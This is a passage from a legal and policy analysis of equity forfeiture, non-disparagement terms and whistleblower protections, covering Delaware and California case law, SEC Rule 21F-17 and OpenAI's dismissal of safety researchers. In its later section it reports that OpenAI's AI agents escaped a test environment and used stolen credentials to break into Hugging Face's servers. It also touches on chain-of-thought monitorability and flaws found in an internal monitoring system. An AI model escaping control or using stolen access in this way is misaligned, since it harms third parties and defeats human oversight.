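The reasoning is harder to apply to criticism than to competition. A competitor can replace what a recruit forfeits, but nobody has a similar reason to compensate a researcher who forfeits $2 million by publishing a safety warning, so the forfeiture comes much closer to banning the warning. Cantor's agreement also allowed forfeiture for disparaging the firm in the media, and let the managing partner decide whether someone had done so. The Supreme Court did not have to consider that trigger, because competing was enough to justify the forfeiture.

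Traynor pointed out that the six had benefited, as partners, when Cantor enforced the clause against others. This is a fair answer to their complaint, but it also illustrates Williamson's worry about holders who profit from seizing a hostage. Cantor's internal documents suggest that it used the clause to avoid paying about 40 per cent of former partners.

### Taking back eight years of shares

Robert Rutledge earned $109,000 a year as a plant manager at LKQ, which sells recycled car parts. He resigned in 2021 and soon joined a competitor. If he competed within nine months of leaving, his share agreements required him to give up his awards and hand over the proceeds of any shares he had already sold. LKQ demanded eight years of proceeds, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

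A federal appeals court asked Delaware's Supreme Court whether the *Ainslie* rule applied to ordinary share awards. In *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge* (Seitz, 2024), the Delaware court answered that it did, and that the rule covered clawback as well as forfeiture. The court reasoned that companies would offer employees fewer extra benefits if judges did not enforce the attached terms. It also relied on two earlier cases in which executives had to return share profits of about $200,000 and $180,000.

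The argument about conditions seems weaker in LKQ's case. Cantor could say that its duty to pay had never arisen, but LKQ had paid Rutledge years earlier and wanted back money he might have spent. Seitz left open the possibility that judges should review a clawback for reasonableness if it is so long and ruinous that an unsophisticated employee has no real choice. An AI researcher with $10 million in shares and the means to hire a lawyer would find it hard to meet that description. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, reports that the federal court then sent the case back to establish whether Rutledge had broken the agreements.

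At the hearing in Delaware, Rutledge's lawyer proposed fourteen factors that courts should consider before enforcing such a clause. According to Bloomberg Law's *Delaware Court Weighs Free Market, Clawbacks in Noncompete Pacts*, Chief Justice Collins Seitz replied, "Why shouldn't we let the market work this out?" Market competition can discourage harsh terms if recruits know about them and can compare employers, but the secrecy clause in OpenAI's release helped keep recruits from learning the release's terms.

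LKQ's forfeiture clause also covered work for any business "prejudicial to or in conflict with" LKQ's interests, not only for competitors. An AI company with the same wording could argue that the clause applied to a researcher who joined a firm that tests the company's models and publishes the failures.

### Keeping the shares and the promise

In 2021 North American Fire bought a fire-alarm company that Alan Doorly had founded with his brother. Doorly stayed on, and in 2022 he received 300,000 units in the parent company in return for promising not to compete, poach staff or customers, or misuse confidential information. In December 2023 North American Fire discovered that he had set up a competing business. It dismissed him and cancelled all his units, vested and unvested, then sued him for breaking his promises.

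The Court of Chancery dismissed the claims in March 2025. It held that the units were the only consideration Doorly had received for his promises, so he was no longer bound once the company took the units back. Mondaq's *Delaware Courts Limit Noncompete Enforcement in Incentive Plans* counts three trial courts that ruled similarly, which in practice forced companies to choose between taking the units and enforcing the promises. By the same logic, an employee who lost $2 million for criticising the company would have been free to go on criticising it, and a company would have had to consider this before seizing anything.

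The Delaware Supreme Court removed that constraint on 3 February 2026 in *North American Fire Ultimate Holdings, LP v. Alan Doorly*. It held that judges must look for consideration at the time the parties signed. Doorly's units had real value then, and losing them later did not undo that consideration, much as a share purchase remains binding if the shares become worthless. The company could therefore cancel the units and still sue to enforce the restrictions he had agreed to, but the court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether those restrictions were enforceable.

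Delaware judges still often refuse to enforce non-competes that lack reasonable limits on time, place and type of work, according to Foley & Lardner's *Consider This* (2026). Forfeiture clauses are not subject to this test, so an employer's lawyers have good reason to rely on them.

### When the company overreaches

Two recent cases against Fairstead, an affordable-housing investor, show that Delaware judges limit what companies can seize. John Tatum built a profitable part of the business and held a 5.25 per cent interest in it. After he resigned, Fairstead exercised a right to buy him out, but ignored the contract's valuation process and made him a low offer. When he refused, Fairstead retroactively declared that it had dismissed him for cause and that he had forfeited everything. In *Tatum v. Fairstead Affordable LLC* (Laster, 2025), the court ruled for Tatum on every issue except his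 copying and keeping company documents, for which he owed Fairstead the cost of its investigation.

His colleague William Blodgett had behaved worse, sending confidential valuations and business plans to investment offices connected with his wealthy in-laws while he planned a possible competitor. Fairstead dismissed him and cancelled all his equity. Bloomberg Law's *Housing Investor Tied to Tisch, Sussman Beats Equity Seizure Bid* (2026) reports that the equity included a 15 per cent stake in the firm's share of investment profits. An arbitrator found that Blodgett had broken his employment agreement, but that the agreement allowed Fairstead to take only his interest in pending deals.

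Fairstead then tried to take the rest under separate agreements that governed its limited liability companies (LLCs), businesses whose owners can write most of the rules themselves. In May 2026 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that Blodgett's misbehavior as an employee did not break his obligations as a part-owner, according to HRD's *Court limits employer's right to cancel fired exec's equity for cause*. Laster also warned that companies were increasingly putting employment restrictions into LLC agreements to take advantage of Delaware's respect for contracts.

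OpenAI's employees held their units through an LLC, Aestas. Blodgett's argument might have helped someone whose units OpenAI tried to take under its general powers in the Aestas documents, but it would have been less useful against the sixty-day condition, which applied expressly to departing employees.

### California's protections

California voids contracts that restrain people from working in a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a company. Its Supreme Court applied this rule to forfeiture in *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley Corp.* (1965), holding that an employer could not stop a retired employee's pension because he went to work for a competitor. Traynor cites *Muggill* among the decisions from other states that treat forfeiture as a restraint on competition, and declines to follow them.

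Federal judges were once more lenient towards employers. In *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999), a federal appeals court allowed IBM to seek more than $900,000 in option profits from a California employee who had joined a competitor. The court reasoned partly that California law permitted narrow restraints on competition. The state's Supreme Court rejected that exception in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), so *Bajorek* is now a poor guide to how a California judge would rule.

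These rulings protect people who leave for a competitor. Criticising a former employer is not obviously practising a trade, so a critic would probably have to rely on other laws.

California's wage laws might help departing employees keep their equity. An employer must promptly pay a departing employee everything they have earned, may not take back wages it has paid, and may not make an employee sign away a claim to wages due unless it has already paid them. But it can be hard to decide when shares have been earned. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), a stockbroker had chosen to take part of his pay as discounted shares that vested after two years. He resigned before they vested and lost both the shares and the pay he had put into them. The California Supreme Court ruled for Citigroup because he had not met the vesting condition he had agreed to, and so had not earned the shares.

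Someone who has stayed until the vesting date has a much better case. But an employer could reply that the contract set a second condition, such as signing a release on departure, and that the employee had not earned the shares until they met it. Whether equity counts as wages is also disputed. *Bajorek* held that stock options are not wages, and profit-sharing units in an LLC resemble ordinary pay even less.

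Since 2022, California has also barred employers from using departure agreements to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. Any ban on criticism in such an agreement must state this exception, and the employer must give the person at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadlines may have met that minimum. The law would have protected a former employee who exposed harassment or fraud, but not one who warned that a lawful product was dangerous.

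Federal labour law offered another argument after February 2023, when the National Labor Relations Board, which protects employees' right to act together over pay and conditions, decided *McLaren Macomb*. A Michigan hospital had offered eleven laid-off workers severance agreements that barred them from disparaging it or revealing the terms. The Board ruled that offering these agreements was unlawful, whether or not anyone signed. A federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital in 2024 but did not decide whether the Board's broader rule was correct. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, withdrew guidance that had interpreted the ruling broadly. This left the precedent in place but made prosecutions under it less likely.

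The ruling might not have protected departing OpenAI employees anyway. Labour law does not protect supervisors and managers in this way, and it covers complaints about working conditions more clearly than warnings about public danger. OpenAI's release also exempted collective action that labour law protects.

### Would OpenAI's terms have held up?

No court ruled on OpenAI's departure terms before the company withdrew them in 2024. An employee challenging them would probably have started with the meaning of "release". The employee could have argued that signing an ordinary waiver of legal claims satisfied the grant agreement, and that OpenAI had no right to add a ban on criticism.

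It is a stretch to say that someone who agrees to drop their legal claims has also agreed to an undisclosed lifelong ban on criticism. OpenAI could have answered that a contract can define a word in any way, and that its well-paid employees could have asked to see the release before they joined. The strength of that answer would depend on the precise wording of the grant agreement.

The second objection is that OpenAI gave no consideration for the promise of silence, since the units had already vested. *Doorly* doesn't help OpenAI here, because both sides in that case accepted that the units were adequate consideration when Doorly signed. OpenAI's departing employees could have argued that there was none even when they signed. The objection would have failed for anyone who received severance pay, and perhaps for senior people whom OpenAI promised not to criticise in return.

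OpenAI's best reply would have been that the units never belonged to employees unconditionally, because the grant agreement had always required a release. A lesser-known part of the Cantor case gives this argument some support. Brad Ainslie refused to sign a release of his claims against the firm, and Cantor withheld the first payment otherwise due to him on leaving. The trial court sided with Cantor on that point, and Ainslie did not appeal. If OpenAI had asked only for a waiver of claims, it would have had a fairly strong case in Delaware. The *Cantor* opinion does not mention any ban on criticism in the release Ainslie refused, so it helps OpenAI much less with the rest of its document.

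Much would have depended on which state's law governed. Delaware's LLC statute, like its partnership statute, allows penalties and forfeitures that ordinary contract law discourages. But since 2017 California has let employees void terms their employer imposed as a condition of employment if those terms deprive them of California's protections in a dispute that arose there. This doesn't apply if the employee's own lawyer negotiated the choice of law. Delaware judges don't always apply Delaware law either. In *Focus Financial Partners v. Holsopple* (2020), Laster applied California law to restrictions in a California employee's unit agreements, despite their Delaware choice-of-law terms. OpenAI might have replied that its unit agreements concerned investments, not employment, but Laster later viewed that kind of argument with suspicion in Blodgett's case.

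The threat to keep people out of tender offers would have been harder to challenge, because it took no units away and the holding company had sole discretion over who could sell. Delaware law doesn't allow an LLC agreement to remove the implied duty to deal in good faith, and using that discretion to pressure people into silence may breach that duty. But judges apply the duty sparingly where a contract grants such broad discretion.

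On these arguments, a departing employee who refused to promise silence but offered to sign an ordinary waiver would probably have kept the units. An employee who refused to sign anything would have been at greater risk of losing them, and one whom OpenAI excluded from the tender offers might have had no remedy.

### Why a doubtful clause still binds

An employee who would probably win in court still risks losing most of their savings. The leaver in the earlier example has $2 million in vested units and values the freedom to criticise the company at $50,000. If the company cancels the units, each side will spend $300,000 on lawyers, and the loser will pay for both, as OpenAI's release normally required. An employee who wins gets the units back and pays no legal fees, but one who loses is $2.6 million worse off.

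If the employee's lawyer puts the chance of winning at 90 per cent, the expected loss from refusing to sign is still $260,000, more than five times what the freedom to criticise is worth to the employee. Refusing makes financial sense only if the chance of winning is above 98 per cent, and few lawyers would be that confident about an untested clause. These figures are invented, but the result holds whenever the stake is many times larger than the value of speaking.

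The company risks much less. If it loses, the employee keeps units the company had already promised, and the company pays some legal fees. It can also back down if an employee seems determined to fight, much as OpenAI changed its threat when one departing employee sought legal advice. A legally doubtful clause therefore works best on people who can't afford to challenge it or don't know it is doubtful.

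If the same employee were leaving for a competitor, and the new job were worth an extra $1 million, they could rationally risk the $2.6 million as long as the chance of losing it was below about 38 per cent. The competitor might also pay the legal costs. This may help explain why the leading cases are about bankers, managers and founders who went into competition, and not about critics, who are easier to deter and so seldom go to court.

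Litigation also takes years. More than twelve years after the last of the Cantor partners left, Delaware's Supreme Court sent their case back to the lower court to decide whether there was any real dispute that they had competed. Tatum won almost completely, but only after twenty depositions and a five-day trial with 2,593 exhibits. His case produced a public judgment that others could use, whereas OpenAI's release sent disputes to private arbitration, where one employee's win might have done little to reassure the next.

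California has tried to make it easier for employees to find out that a non-compete is void. A law that took effect in January 2024 bars employers from including void non-competes in employment contracts, and it gave them until 14 February to tell affected current and recent employees in writing that the clause was void. An employee who receives such a letter does not need to pay a lawyer or risk any shares to find out. The law did not require similar letters about bans on criticism.

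## D. E. Shaw and the US rule against impeding whistleblowers

A contract that keeps an employee from talking to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the sale of shares and other investments, is much harder to defend legally than an ordinary ban on criticism. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to pay people whose reports of securities law violations lead to penalties of more than $1 million. They receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. Employers could easily defeat this scheme by making staff promise not to report, so the SEC added Rule 21F-17, which took effect on 12 August 2011.

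Under the current text, in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, no person "may take any action to impede an individual" from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation. This includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, although lawyers must still keep most of their clients' secrets. The violation need only be possible, so employees are entitled to speak even if they turn out to be wrong.

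The rule applies to any "person", which in American law can be a company, and it is not limited to companies listed on a stock market. Private companies also sell shares to investors, and can lie to them. Ogletree Deakins reported that in September 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, agreed to pay $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up any SEC whistleblower reward. Some lawyers think the SEC exceeded its powers by extending the rule to everyone, but a federal court in New York rejected this argument, according to the National Law Review.

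### What D. E. Shaw's leavers had to declare

D. E. Shaw is a New York investment firm that mainly runs hedge funds. In 2023 it had more than 750 employees and managed about $109 billion. The SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023) describes two documents that together discouraged the firm's staff from going to the authorities. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

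The first was the employment agreement that recruits signed until April 2019. It barred them, even after they left, from giving outsiders confidential information unless the firm agreed or the law required it. Confidential information included anything learned at work that could reasonably be expected to harm the firm if it got out. Evidence of fraud would normally fit that description, and the agreement made no exception for volunteering it to the SEC.

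The second was a release that the firm required about 400 departing employees to sign between August 2011 and June 2023. Signers declared that they had "not made, filed or lodged any complaints, charges, or lawsuits" against the firm with any government agency, official or court. In return they received deferred pay and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars. After September 2019, some people who resigned also had to sign a termination agreement. If they refused to sign the release, or withdrew their signature, they had to return any deferred pay already received and pay the firm's legal costs of recovering it.

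Most employees' original contracts did not mention the release, so they had no more warning of it than OpenAI's recruits had of the ban on criticism. A supplement to managing directors' contracts did mention it. Managing directors had to sign the release, as did dismissed employees and people bound by non-competes. The SEC observed that managing directors and people with non-competes generally had greater access to confidential information than other staff, which also made them the most likely to know about any wrongdoing.

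The deferred pay was a hostage that employees could lose for having complained to the government. For example, a trader who reported the firm to the SEC in 2015 and left in 2018 with $2 million of deferred pay due would have had to either refuse to sign the declaration that they had made no complaint and forfeit the money, or sign it falsely and give the firm an argument for taking the money back. A colleague who had never complained could sign truthfully. Going to the SEC the next day would not make the declaration false, but the colleague would still be bound by the confidentiality promise in the employment agreement.

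The declaration also helped the firm find out who had complained. The SEC accepts anonymous tips, and an informant who wants a reward can stay anonymous by using a lawyer, so an employer may never discover who reported it. But a departing employee who gives up $2 million by refusing to sign a routine form strongly suggests that they have complained. For anyone unwilling to lie, the form raised p, the chance of detection in the condition G < p × H, from perhaps very little to nearly one. It could therefore deter employees who knew about it from complaining, even years before they left.

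The SEC's rewards do little to offset the loss of a hostage this large. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the SEC paid about $60 million to 48 whistleblowers, an average of $1.25 million, and received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals, according to Orrick (2026). Most of these would never have earned a reward, and a well-placed insider has far better odds than the average informant. But even a one-in-five chance of $1.25 million is worth only $250,000, an eighth of what the trader would lose.

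The SEC knew of only one former D. E. Shaw employee, across 400 releases and twelve years, whom the confidentiality terms had "initially discouraged" from talking to it. The SEC would mostly hear about such people only if they overcame their reluctance, so its count would miss anyone discouraged for good.

### Three corrections in six years

D. E. Shaw's lawyers noticed the rule long before the SEC investigated the firm. The SEC brought ten cases under the rule between the end of June 2016 and January 2017. On 15 March 2017, D. E. Shaw told all its employees by email that no agreement with the firm prohibited them from giving information to regulators, and that it would not retaliate against anyone who reported a concern in good faith. The firm put similar language into its ethics code and internal reporting policy, which employees had to acknowledge every year. In 2019 it added an exception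 for regulators to its employment agreement and had nearly all current staff sign the new version.

D. E. Shaw did not change the release until June 2023, after the SEC had begun investigating. Until then, employees who had complained to a regulator, as the 2017 email allowed, had to declare when they left that they had not done so in order to receive their deferred pay. An employee could have argued that the email took priority over the release, but risked losing several years' deferred pay if a court disagreed. Google's assurance to former staff about its ban on criticism has a similar weakness.

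The SEC took the same view of the property company CBRE, whose separation agreements also made departing employees declare that they had filed no complaint. CBRE added an exception for the SEC in 2015, but this did not help people who had signed the earlier version. CBRE paid $375,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Developments (September 2023)* (2023). D. E. Shaw eventually addressed this problem in September 2023, when it began writing to former employees who had signed either document since the 2017 email, telling them they could talk to the SEC.

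The SEC censured D. E. Shaw that month and fined it $10 million, or about $25,000 for each departing employee who had signed. The money went to the government, and the SEC did not order the firm to compensate anyone. A commentary on the case, NYU's *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC’s Enforcement*, argues that the SEC should fine companies $510,962 or $1,116,140 for each silencing contract. For 400 releases, the total would have been between $204 million and $446 million. Fines that large would make any firm reconsider such contracts, but they seem out of proportion for a company that copied an old template without thinking about it.

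### The complaint about OpenAI

In July 2024, two months after OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units, the Washington Post published a letter from one or more anonymous whistleblowers to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman. The letter, dated 1 July, asked him to investigate OpenAI's agreements under Rule 21F-17. It accompanied a formal complaint, still confidential, that included copies of the agreements.

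KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release by the whistleblowers' law firm, lists four alleged violations. OpenAI's bans on criticism made no exception for reports to the SEC. Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also had to keep confidential any agreements that themselves broke securities law, and to give up the rewards Congress created for whistleblowers. In their letter, the whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, make the company inform past and present staff of their rights, and fine it for each improper agreement.

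The first two allegations don't fit the release that OpenAI was using in early 2024, which let signatories give information to federal agencies. They presumably concern older versions or other documents. The allegation about rewards fits much better, because that release waived them. The SEC had already penalised several companies for similar terms. It later penalised the shoe retailer Foot Locker (*In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc*, 2026), whose agreements expressly allowed leavers to report to the SEC but not to keep a reward. Foot Locker's leavers gave up rewards in exchange for severance pay, whereas OpenAI's did so to keep units they had already earned.

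Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican who has long campaigned for whistleblowers, took up the complaint. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August, after his staff had twice spoken to OpenAI's staff and requested records. He asked for copies of any revised agreements, and for the number and outcome of SEC investigations of OpenAI since 2023. He also asked how many employees had sought the company's permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had agreed. Any such request would suggest that employees thought they needed permission. He set a deadline of 15 August.

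An OpenAI spokesperson replied through the press that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, and that the company had "voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees" in May, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). The claim about non-disparagement provisions went further than the company's May statement to Bloomberg, which excluded people with mutual clauses. Altman repeated that OpenAI had given up its right to cancel vested equity. Neither statement addressed the waiver of rewards. Grassley's office said at the time that OpenAI had not yet provided the documents.

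No outcome of the complaint was public by early December 2026. The SEC had announced no case against OpenAI over the agreements, and no reply to Senator Grassley's three questions appears to have been published. Grassley later proposed a law to protect AI whistleblowers, and *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from his office, cites his letter as background.

The SEC seldom confirms that it is investigating a company or announces that it has stopped. Orrick notes that the agency closed 1,095 matters without action in fiscal 2025. Outsiders can't tell whether the SEC ever opened an investigation into OpenAI or, if it did, whether that investigation continues or was among those closed. The SEC generally has five years to seek a fine, so it could still seek one until 2029 over releases that OpenAI's employees signed in early 2024.

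### When a safety warning is a securities matter

The rule protects reports of securities violations, and most dangers from AI are not securities violations. But a company may commit one if it misleads investors about a danger. If OpenAI told investors that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, an engineer who knew that it had skipped the tests on one could report a possible fraud to the SEC. If OpenAI had instead told investors truthfully that its models might cause a catastrophe and that it would release them anyway, the engineer would have nothing to report under securities law.

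Stock market listings should make the rule more useful to AI employees, because listed companies make many more formal statements to investors. In May 2026 ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to carefully vet the filings for OpenAI's planned listing, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). They were concerned about Altman's personal investments in companies that do business with OpenAI, a more conventional subject for the SEC than the safety of a model.

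The rule also covers only communication with the SEC's staff. D. E. Shaw's declaration covered complaints to any government body, but the SEC could act only because it was one of them. The rule would not have helped Kokotajlo or Coxon, who warned the public. A whistleblower who goes to the press first also can't count on a reward. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* reports that in 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the denial of an award to a man who had told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme, because he gave the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way.

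Companies could also challenge the SEC's reading of its own rule. The SEC treats a clause's wording alone as an impediment, even when the company has never enforced the clause and no employee is known to have kept quiet. Every company charged over such wording has settled, according to Troutman's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026), so no court has decided whether these clauses impede anyone. The Glassdoor study suggests that secrecy agreements discourage people from speaking, but it measured anonymous workplace reviews, not reports to regulators.

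### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The SEC frequently brought cases under the rule in the year after the D. E. Shaw settlement. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million over confidentiality agreements with its clients. That September, the SEC settled with seven companies at once for a total of more than $3 million, the National Law Review reported.

The SEC reached no new settlement for sixteen months after January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to the presidency and Gensler left the agency. The next, with Foot Locker on 22 May 2026, was the first under the new chairman, Paul Atkins, and appears to be the only one so far. Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s FY 2025 Enforcement Results* describes whistleblower cases as "notably absent" from the results for that fiscal year.

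Foot Locker paid $148,000 over agreements that 148 departing employees signed between July 2020 and June 2024. The company had begun removing the waiver before the SEC contacted it, but missed some templates. The SEC knew of no case in which the company had enforced the waiver or the waiver had deterred anyone.

Law firms disagree about how much to infer from the case. Troutman sees continuity with Gensler's SEC, while Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) suggests that the current SEC may be less active but will still pursue wording it considers clearly unlawful. Debevoise's description seems closer, since the SEC has brought one case in almost two years. The SEC still objects to the same wording, but an employer that uses it is now much less likely to face a case.

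The SEC has become less active in general. It brought 583 enforcement actions in fiscal 2024 but only 348 in fiscal 2026, and it stressed fraud, market manipulation and harm to investors when it announced the results (SEC, 2026). Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division* reports that the agency has lost hundreds of enforcement staff in two years. Hodgkins, in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*, attributes the drop in enforcement to the decision to put fraud ahead of technical violations. The SEC could easily classify a release that nobody has enforced as a technical violation.

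By contrast, the SEC's whistleblower awards more than doubled in fiscal 2026, according to Smoak (2026), *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. Larger or more frequent awards give employees more reason to report, but cases can take years, so one year's awards mostly reflect tips from long before.

Debevoise points out that Foot Locker's penalty was exactly $1,000 per agreement and could become a benchmark. If 500 people signed OpenAI's release, the upper estimate, a fine at that rate would be $500,000. At D. E. Shaw's rate, it would be $12.5 million. Even the larger fine would be only $2.5 million more than the $10 million in equity that a single current employee could sell in some of OpenAI's early tender offers.

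## OpenAI's 2026 dismissals and the laws protecting AI whistleblowers

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. They replied that they had been doing their jobs. The dispute is mainly about their contacts with outside safety researchers, not with the SEC, so Rule 21F-17 would have helped them little. California has had a law protecting AI whistleblowers since January 2026, and Congress is considering others, but these might not have protected the researchers either.

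### Two accounts of the dismissals

In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI let two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records for six days. Korbak was METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni also worked on it. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

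OpenAI said the three safety researchers it dismissed had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It described a breach of trust but did not say what they had done, and it denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers gave their side on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* argues that the company was still writing its policies during the unprecedented Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules as they stood. Korbak wrote separately that the head of safety had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing.

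Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. Researchers can often detect a model's bad intentions by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, but some new designs might make that reasoning harder to read or remove it. According to the letter, Balesni discussed the project with directors and top executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. He says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations.

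In Wang's case, OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but they didn't, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

All three deny leaking the information behind a September article in The Information about a technique used in OpenAI's Astra model. They point out that the article hurt their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for designs that are hard to monitor.

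On 22 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, on the messaging app Signal. According to EconoTimes' summary of the report, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), OpenAI said that it had not approved Signal but that using the app was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt has worked for Redwood Research, one of the two organisations OpenAI had let in, but this doesn't establish that the chats were part of the authorised investigation.

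OpenAI said that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link this to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). However, it told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that this work was part of the problem (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). METR declined to comment.

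The public still doesn't know what information the researchers shared, who received it or which written rule they broke. OpenAI may have good reason not to publish the details, since they could reveal secrets it wants to protect. But if Korbak's account is right, OpenAI also would not give him the details in writing, and the need for secrecy doesn't explain that, because he already knew what he had told METR.

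### What happened to their shares

Neither OpenAI nor the three researchers appear to have said what happened to the researchers' shares, and the open letter does not mention the shares. The researchers presumably lost any that had not yet vested. Wang returned to OpenAI in 2025, so if she received shares then on the usual four-year vesting schedule, more than half of them would still have been unvested.

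Their vested shares should be safe if OpenAI keeps its 2024 promise never to take them away. They may also have sold some in the tender offer that August. All three publicly criticised the company within about two weeks of losing their jobs, so either they had not promised to stay silent or they were willing to break that promise. This is mildly encouraging evidence that OpenAI has stopped requiring departing employees to promise silence. It doesn't show what the company can do with the shares of someone it has dismissed for misconduct.

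For the staff who remain, dismissal is the more relevant threat. Wang wrote that the message to them was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". An OpenAI research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns, and that it "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, including one to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

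Clear rules would matter a lot to someone with unvested shares. In the condition G < (p − q) × H, vague rules raise q, the chance of losing the hostage without having broken a promise. Suppose a researcher has $3 million in unvested shares and thinks there is a one-in-fifty chance that a frank call to METR will lead to dismissal. Many people would leave that call to a colleague, because it carries an expected loss of $60,000 and no personal gain.

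### A leak or part of the job

Suppose a researcher tells METR how a new model design hides part of the model's reasoning. METR needs to know this to judge whether the company can still monitor its models. But the researcher has also described an unreleased product to someone outside the company. Whether this is a leak or safety work depends on what the company had authorised, which the two sides dispute.

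Korbak's comment that "talking to METR was my job" is a good answer to a charge that he talked to METR at all, but a weaker one if he told METR something outside the agreed scope. Similarly, executives who supported Balesni's project may not have approved every document he sent to people at other companies. But a company that asks someone to build trust with outside investigators before it has written rules for doing so can't fairly treat each frank conversation as a betrayal.

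A careful safety researcher might routinely use disappearing messages to protect conversations from anyone who later steals or searches a phone, but so might someone passing on secrets, so using them doesn't show which was happening. They also destroy the record that could have shown it. An employee who expects to have to justify a conversation later would do better to use a company-approved channel and keep a copy.

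Congressman Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers", but that may be the wrong word even on the researchers' own account. They say they were carrying out work their managers had approved, and do not claim that they went to METR to expose wrongdoing their managers were hiding. If so, they believed they had permission, and whistleblower laws mostly protect people who disclose things without it.

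### Why companies want to control outside contacts

An employee who sends a design to a trusted expert can't take it back. The expert may show it to colleagues, keep it on a badly protected laptop or later join a competitor. Safety researchers often move between AI companies and the organisations that evaluate them, so a company might reasonably worry about all three, even if everyone means well. When work spans several companies, competitors that exchange details of unreleased products may also break competition law.

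OpenAI also had particular reasons for concern. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. After such an incident, security staff will scrutinize employees who send secrets through an unapproved app, and they can't tell from a phone what those employees intended.

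The strongest argument for confidentiality may be that outside scrutiny depends on it. A company is more likely to show METR its internal records if it can decide what METR sees and hold METR to a contract. If employees privately share what the company withheld, executives may respond by letting evaluators see less. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an organisation that studies law and AI, says he knows of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations, and that such disclosures "probably shouldn't be" protected.

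But an evaluator that sees only what the company chooses to show can miss what it would prefer to hide. METR and Redwood also spent three weeks that summer testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found vulnerabilities in the historical version they examined. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI told METR that it had fixed the ones affecting its live systems, but METR had not evaluated this claim. An employee who knew that one of the fixes had failed would be an obvious source for METR.

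Confidentiality is therefore much easier to justify for technical designs than for the existence of a danger. An employee can usually warn that a company has stopped monitoring a model without explaining how the model works. The need for confidentiality is also a reason to have approved channels, redacted documents and written rules, and the three researchers themselves asked for written rules.

### California's SB 53

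SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, regulates companies that train AI models with very large amounts of computing power. Its whistleblower protections cover only employees whose work is assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak, Wang and Balesni would probably qualify, but an engineer who maintained the company's servers and noticed such a risk probably would not.

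The law protects two kinds of report. In one, the employee reasonably believes that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a model helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

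The Hugging Face break-in was the right type of incident, but it did far less harm. An employee who had predicted it exactly, and expected nothing worse, might not have been protected for warning about the danger. The same employee would have had a much better claim if they had expected the weakness to lead to an attack on a power grid.

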